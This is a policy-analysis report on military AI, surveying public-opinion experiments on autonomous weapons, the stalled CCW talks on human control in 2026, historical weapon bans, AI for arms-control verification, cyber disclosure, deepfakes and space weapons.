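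The strikes on Iran also show that AI for reconnaissance can't always be separated from AI for weapons. The study rated the first as fairly benign and the second as harmful, but software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets does both jobs. The experts hoped that better information would help commanders spare civilians. It can if commanders use it to choose targets more carefully, but they can also use it to strike more targets.

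Some of these errors were predictable. *Negative Multiplicity* cites research showing that forecasters do better with physical technologies than with those that process information, and that experts have been poor at predicting progress in AI. It also concedes that its Western panel tended to count American advantages as stabilising. *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a later report by Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto from a think tank in The Hague, finds that alarm about emerging technologies in general is often exaggerated, but that specific threats to nuclear forces are real. This is a reason to give more weight to the experts' comments on particular dangers, such as the blinding of early-warning satellites, than to the average scores.

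### Moral conviction or framing?

Public opinion has an unusual legal role in the debate about autonomous weapons because the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, appeals to the "public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that widespread revulsion therefore counts against autonomous weapons even without a ban. Early polls seemed to help their case. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed such weapons and 53 per cent backed the campaign to ban them.

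The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that figures like these reflect a fixed moral view. In a survey experiment, he gave randomly chosen respondents different information and compared their answers. Support rose when Americans read that other countries were developing autonomous weapons, or that using them would protect American troops. In a more recent Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent were in favour, but here too opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was already working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

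Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies campaigns against weapons, objected to Horowitz's method in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had given his respondents practical reasons to approve of the weapons but had not mentioned unwanted side effects or moral concerns. In her view, he had measured when people will depart from their initial moral position if an expert invites them to, not the public conscience itself. Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure attitudes independent of context. He argued that opposition is "contextual" and that varying the context is the normal way to show this.

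They disagree less about the data than about which answer counts as a person's real view. Science fiction may shape a good deal of what people answer without context, and answers given after a scenario depend partly on how it was written. A change of mind also doesn't prove that a person had no moral conviction, since people who sincerely object to lying will still lie to save a life. Carpenter's narrower complaint is stronger, because an experiment that presents only a weapon's advantages can measure only how far those advantages raise support.

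### From "Algorithmic Aversion?" to "Mind over Metal"

Later experiments also tested the arguments against the weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 study of Americans by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka at Charles University in Prague, examined three common objections: that the machines are prone to accidents, that nobody can be held responsible for what they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Concern about accidents was most strongly linked to people's attitudes. Telling participants explicitly that a commander would be responsible did not reduce opposition, and there was limited evidence that concern for dignity increased it.

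The weak result for dignity has two possible explanations. Most people may care more about what the weapon does than about whether a human or a machine decides to fire it. Or they may already think of a machine killing a human being when they hear of such a weapon, so that a reminder adds little. A survey experiment measures how new information changes people's answers, so it can miss a conviction they already hold.

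Rosendorf then extended the work with his Prague co-authors and Anja Dahlmann of the IFSH. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (International Studies Quarterly, 2026), reports a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

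The experiment varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Varying the enemy addressed a weakness in earlier research. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains that previous experiments were almost all American and often used terrorists as targets, which may have inflated approval. In the new experiment, information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

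The new design answers part of Carpenter's criticism. Respondents learn about a serious side effect, and the results suggest that hatred of terrorists did not produce the earlier findings, although a null result cannot exclude a small effect. The results also make it less likely that sensitivity to risk is unique to Americans. But the risk of hitting the wrong target is still a practical consideration, and someone who thinks that machines must never kill would object just as much to a machine that never missed. To find such people, researchers have to look for respondents who still reject the machine when it makes fewer mistakes than a human.

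### The nine-country survey

Jungherr and colleagues measured support for the moral principle directly. Between January and March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated their agreement with statements, including one that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. The table shows the average ratings for three of the six uses and for that statement.

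| Country | Analyse satellite images for supply routes | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Agreement: machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
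| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Even so, only the British average fell on the negative side of the scale. (The study gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. The correction does not change the finding.)

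The last two columns are hard to reconcile. In Spain, agreement that machines should never decide alone averaged 6.09, yet support for a system that does so averaged 4.87. Many people apparently endorsed both. The wording probably raised support for the system, because the question described an AI-controlled "defence system" destroying "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds more like shooting down missiles than hunting people through a city. The statement of principle is easy to agree with because agreeing requires no sacrifice. So Carpenter is right that the moral objection is widespread, but many people set it aside in a concrete military case, as Horowitz would expect.

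The statistical analysis also suggests that opposition in principle had limited influence on support. People whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous weapon only 0.17 points lower, while those whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses together, opposition in principle made practically no difference. Optimism about AI was the best predictor of support, followed by approval of military force in general.

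Optimism about AI may also help to explain the high support in China. China, Taiwan and Spain ranked first, second and third both in optimism about AI and in average support across the six uses. Taiwan, a democracy, rated the autonomous weapon slightly higher than China did. This weakens an explanation that *Mind over Metal* alone might suggest, that China's political system or its restrictions on debate were responsible. Comparisons between countries remain approximate, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently.

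Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them want their own country to have a dangerous technology because rival countries will have it. This explanation would fit the Gallup result, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot confirm it. People who distrusted Russia were also slightly more supportive in Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain. In Germany, moving from complete trust to none corresponded to an increase in support of about a quarter of a point. The identity of the adversary therefore seems to matter little in this survey too.

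The averages in the table probably overstate support somewhat. The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. People with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so the averages underrepresent them. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically in their main analysis, and its conclusions held when they excluded respondents who had rated none of the uses.

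### Opinion and policy

Governments can act without consulting public opinion on autonomous weapons, and none of these surveys measured whether they consider it. Even if the public in many countries agrees, a single state can block a treaty in the CCW. Public opinion could matter more in domestic politics, where a parliament has to approve a purchase or answer for a failed strike. The nine-country survey suggests that a campaign against fully autonomous lethal weapons would find support in those countries, but that a campaign against all military AI would struggle.

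The research area's policy staff can draw a more specific lesson from the experiments, in which the public in four very different countries reacted to the risk of hitting the wrong target. But the researchers described that risk to participants in a few lines of text. In a real war, people would learn about it from armed forces that seldom publish their weapons' error rates, or from reports of a strike that had already gone wrong.

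## Documents, law and ethics: autonomous weapons, military AI, cyber and space

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they have never turned it into a binding rule on human control. Anja Dahlmann, who follows the talks for the institute, led an international expert panel on regulating these weapons before she joined in October 2021, according to her IFSH profile. Her doctoral thesis examines how international norms develop. Her article "Contesting control", published in Contemporary Security Policy on 20 September 2026, deals with "mechanisms of norm stagnation" in the CCW debate. A norm stagnates when states keep affirming it without making it more precise or more binding. Independently of her article, conference documents and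 legal commentary show several ways the norm of human control has stagnated.

### How agreement on human control stalled

Part of the difficulty is wording. Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its military rules. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a swarm of drones has exercised judgment, even if nobody can stop the swarm afterwards. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that a legal duty to keep control is hard to agree on because it needs new diplomatic language and because armed forces are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy.

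The two problems are connected. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the research service of the German Bundestag, lists five criteria for effective control. Operators must understand the system, be able to predict its behaviour, monitor it and intervene effectively, and someone must be answerable for the result. The paper treats drones that have lost their data link as a special case. Nobody can monitor or stop such a drone, yet enemy jamming of the data link is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. A strict duty to remain able to intervene would therefore rule out autonomy where armies find it most useful.

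A definition can also be so narrow that a rule has little effect. In 2018 China proposed five characteristics for the weapons under discussion: they are lethal, act without human involvement at any stage, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so states would give up nothing by banning it, and the ban would leave nearly every system now in development unaffected. The CCW's expert group adopted a report on its 2024 to 2026 sessions by consensus on 4 September 2026. But *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, asks whether the states' common description of the weapons is "consensus without agreement".

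Meanwhile, armed forces are setting their own standards for human control. According to CORDIS, researchers in the EU-funded AutoNorms project found that these norms emerge as militaries design and use weapons and train operators, mostly out of public view. A treaty would have to change more of this existing practice the longer the talks last.

### The Geneva talks in late 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the Saturday morning, after the scheduled end, it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open. A later meeting could adopt the text as a binding protocol, but a single state could block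 that too.

There are 128 states parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Their experts will continue drafting a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The blocking states seem to object to being bound at all, more than to any particular wording. The consensus report in September settled much of the wording, yet eleven weeks later Russia would not even allow the word "negotiations". Løvold also blames the United States in a headline, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* supplies a likely motive in the 2025 US National Security Strategy, which promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

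The case for leaving the CCW has therefore become stronger. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the forum lacked a common purpose and deadlines, and that major military powers used the consensus rule to block what most members wanted. It expected no change, and so far there has been none. Bode et al. (2023) also concluded that progress depends on a group of states leading a process elsewhere. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are precedents, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW without the United States, Russia or China. Minor (2025) argues in *Code and Conflict* that legal rules on autonomous weapons would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out.

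The mine ban also shows the weakness of this approach. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. Autonomous drones are probably more useful to them than mines, so they would have even more reason to leave a treaty restricting such drones if it did not bind Russia.

IFSH researchers wanted to change the CCW's rules instead. In *Rüstungskontrolle für die nächste Bundesregierung*, Fichtlscherer, Fuhrhop and colleagues (2021) advised the next German government to keep consensus as the CCW's goal but press for majority decisions. They also wanted a binding agreement on autonomy in weapons and wanted "meaningful human control" to become a principle of the laws of war. Elvira Rosert, who wrote the chapter on autonomy, had already criticised the campaign for a ban in *How not to stop the killer robots*, written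 with Sauer. That paper proposed contesting the consensus rule inside the CCW, demanding a positive duty of human control instead of a prohibition, and arguing from human dignity. The last proposal looks less promising for winning over the public, given the weak results for dignity in the survey experiments.

Majority voting would also need the agreement of the states that would lose their veto. Even then, a CCW protocol binds only the members that consent to it, so one adopted against Russia's vote would bind Russia no more than a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The advantage of a CCW protocol would be that sceptical governments took part in the negotiations and influenced a text they might join later.

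Defenders of the CCW point to its record. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, a post from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a method that has worked before, in which negotiators identify a feature of a weapon that tends to produce unlawful effects, then write limits that soldiers can follow and experts can review. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* adds that a "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which states already agree.

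This is a good argument for continuing to draft, but it offers no way to overcome a veto. The two strategies can be combined. The expert group could produce a detailed text by 2028, and if Russia or another member then blocks it, willing states could take it to another forum. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) already saw such hybrid processes gaining ground, although the CCW remained the leading forum.

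### Distanced killing and the right time to regulate

Neil Renic, a political scientist who joined the IFSH in 2019, approached these weapons through ethics and history. According to the IFSH review of 2021, his book for Oxford University Press is about the rise of drones and the shift towards killing from a distance at seemingly no risk. This shift raises a moral problem because one traditional justification for soldiers killing one another is that each threatens the other. A drone operator on another continent faces no threat from the man on the screen, who can neither fight back nor easily surrender.

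One can reply that snipers and artillery crews also kill people who cannot reach them, and that commanders ought to protect their own soldiers. A drone operator may also be defending troops in danger on the ground. The objection is therefore strongest where a state kills by drone alone, far from any battle. Renic and his colleagues made a similar distinction in 2021, when they advised Germany to more firmly condemn targeted killing by drone outside active hostilities and to forgo especially destabilising technologies until international rules existed. The Bundestag nevertheless approved weapons for the German Heron TP drones in April 2022.

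The objection specific to autonomous weapons is that no person decides on each killing. The operator's distance from the fighting does not by itself justify a rule on autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone protects its operator just as well.

Renic also studied when states can best regulate a new weapon. If they act early, they know little about how it will work, but if they wait, their armies may already depend on it. The blinding-laser ban, one of his historical cases, came at an unusually good moment. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments considered such lasers science fiction. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a pamphlet that likened them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995 two laser weapons that could blind people went on sale. The danger was now concrete, but no army relied on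 the weapon yet. The United States cancelled its research programme that year and supported negotiations, and the CCW's member states adopted the ban in October.

Older cases show that an early rule can be useful even if it is too narrow or fails at first. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets did not cover bullets that expand in the body, but it helped persuade states to outlaw those in 1899. The same year, states banned bombing from balloons for five years. Most of the major powers lost interest in renewing the ban once aircraft looked useful. The idea of legal limits survived, and in 1977 states agreed on rules for air attacks on targets on land, but only after 78 years and two world wars.

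The laser ban, which the ICRC cites as a precedent for autonomous weapons, is a weak comparison in three respects. First, armies saw little use for blinding lasers, whereas autonomy helps drones work despite jamming and lets one soldier direct many of them. Second, a laser built to blind is a recognisable device, while autonomy can be a software setting, and an update can allow a drone that needed a human command to choose its own targets. Third, doctors can recognise a laser injury, but the wreckage of a drone strike seldom shows whether a person or a program selected the target. The laser ban has no verification system and needed little verification because few states were tempted to cheat.

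The more useful lesson of the laser ban is its narrow scope. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows those that measure distances or guide bombs, so armies gave up one use and kept the technology. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, proposes a similarly narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In principle, such a ban could still allow automatic missile defences. It would not solve the problem of checking software, but armies would have to give up less than under a broader ban, and it would address the use that raises the gravest moral objection.

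### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Physicist Christian Alwardt led the project "Algorithms and artificial intelligence as game changer?" from October 2019 to March 2021, with funding from the German Foundation for Peace Research. The project aimed to survey the technical uses of AI in modern weapon systems. Alwardt concentrated on how armed forces use the growing volume of sensor data and what this adds to the abilities of weapon platforms. A sensor on an aircraft or drone can record far more than a crew can examine. Software can pick out likely vehicles or radar signals, and the system then passes them to a person or acts on them itself.

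That focus on data is still relevant, but the focus on individual platforms is dated because much military AI now works in headquarters, where it combines data from many sources and proposes targets. American forces reportedly used AI this way in Iran. SIPRI points out that such decision-support systems fall outside the usual focus of the CCW talks because a person still orders the attack. Some experts nevertheless think they raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns. If an officer has only seconds to approve each proposal, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon. The international REAIM summits on responsible military AI cover these systems but cannot make law.

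AI could also help enforce arms control. In September 2026 Alexander Kelle published a working paper on AI assurance for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the ban on chemical weapons. Assurance means producing evidence that a system is reliable enough for its task. The OPCW receives declarations on chemicals and plants from its members and sends inspectors to verify them, so it has plenty of data that software could search for anomalies.

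A hypothetical example shows why a high accuracy rate would not be enough. Suppose software screens 10,000 records, ten of which conceal a violation. It finds nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless records, or about 100. Only about one in twelve of its warnings is then correct. That may be acceptable if analysts only use the warnings to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. An accused state would also want to know how the software reached its result. Both sides would have to trust the system, as they would with information barriers for warheads.

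### Cyber weapons, network equipment and deepfakes

Inspectors can count missiles, but a limit on the number of programs would be meaningless because anyone can copy software in seconds. The same program may also be used to test a network's security or to break into it. Inspection is even harder, because many cyber weapons exploit a flaw that the defender does not know about. Showing such a weapon to an inspector reveals the flaw, which the defender can then repair.

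Jantje Silomon, a computer and political scientist who worked in the core project until the end of 2020, studied "bottom-up" initiatives that make use of this weakness. In these initiatives, civil society finds security flaws, warns those affected and helps to close them, without government direction. Typically, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Once users install the repair, no attacker can use the flaw against them, including any government that had kept it secret. This has the effect of disarmament without a treaty, and anyone with the program can check that the flaw is gone.

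The approach cannot remove flaws that nobody reports, and governments have reasons to keep some flaws secret. Fichtlscherer and colleagues warned that "hack-backs", in which a state breaks into an attacker's network, often depend on withheld flaws. They recommended that a standing subcommittee of the Bundestag authorise any such operation, and that Germany press for a ban on cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Nobody could verify that ban in advance, but nuclear powers have a strong interest in avoiding a false alarm.

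Disclosure also does little against an attacker who gets into the supply chain. In the SolarWinds case, which the IFSH review mentions, intruders reached US government agencies by hiding malicious code in a supplier's software updates. Lena-Sophie Drews and Antonia Bulfon discussed a related risk in an October 2026 policy paper on the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Inspecting a router proves little about its future behaviour, because the next update can change it. Governments therefore tend to restrict the supplier instead of checking each device. In 2024, Germany agreed with its network operators that they would remove critical Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. This avoids the verification problem but requires new equipment and risks Chinese retaliation.

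Mateusz Łabuz works on deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI. The EU's AI Act generally requires their makers to disclose that the content is artificial. In a 2025 article on political advertising, Łabuz and his co-authors asked whether regulators could learn from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced. A campaign may similarly brighten a candidate's face, smooth her voice and correct a stumble. No single change turns the recording into a fake, but the law still has to decide when voters need a warning. A labelling rule can work for parties that fear a fine, but a foreign intelligence service that wants to deceive voters will ignore it.

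### Space

Space is a small part of the group's recent work, although anti-satellite weapons ranked worst in its 2022 forecast. Only one of the research area's 2025 and 2026 publications that IFSH lists mentions space in its title. This June 2026 policy brief for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, by Lucian Bumeder, Tobias Fella, Götz Neuneck and others, covers possible cooperation between Europe and China on AI, space, nuclear risks and arms control.

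Europe and China take different positions on space weapons. Since 2008, China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. Western governments object that it has no means of verification and would still allow ground-launched missiles to destroy satellites. Germany and other European states have instead promised not to carry out destructive tests of such missiles, but in 2022 China voted against a UN resolution calling for the same commitment.

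A ban on destructive tests would be comparatively easy to verify, because an exploding satellite leaves debris that radars in many countries can track. It would not cover one satellite approaching another, since that manoeuvre can be used for repair, spying or attack. For such approaches, Europe and China could more easily agree on minimum distances and advance notice than on a definition of a space weapon.
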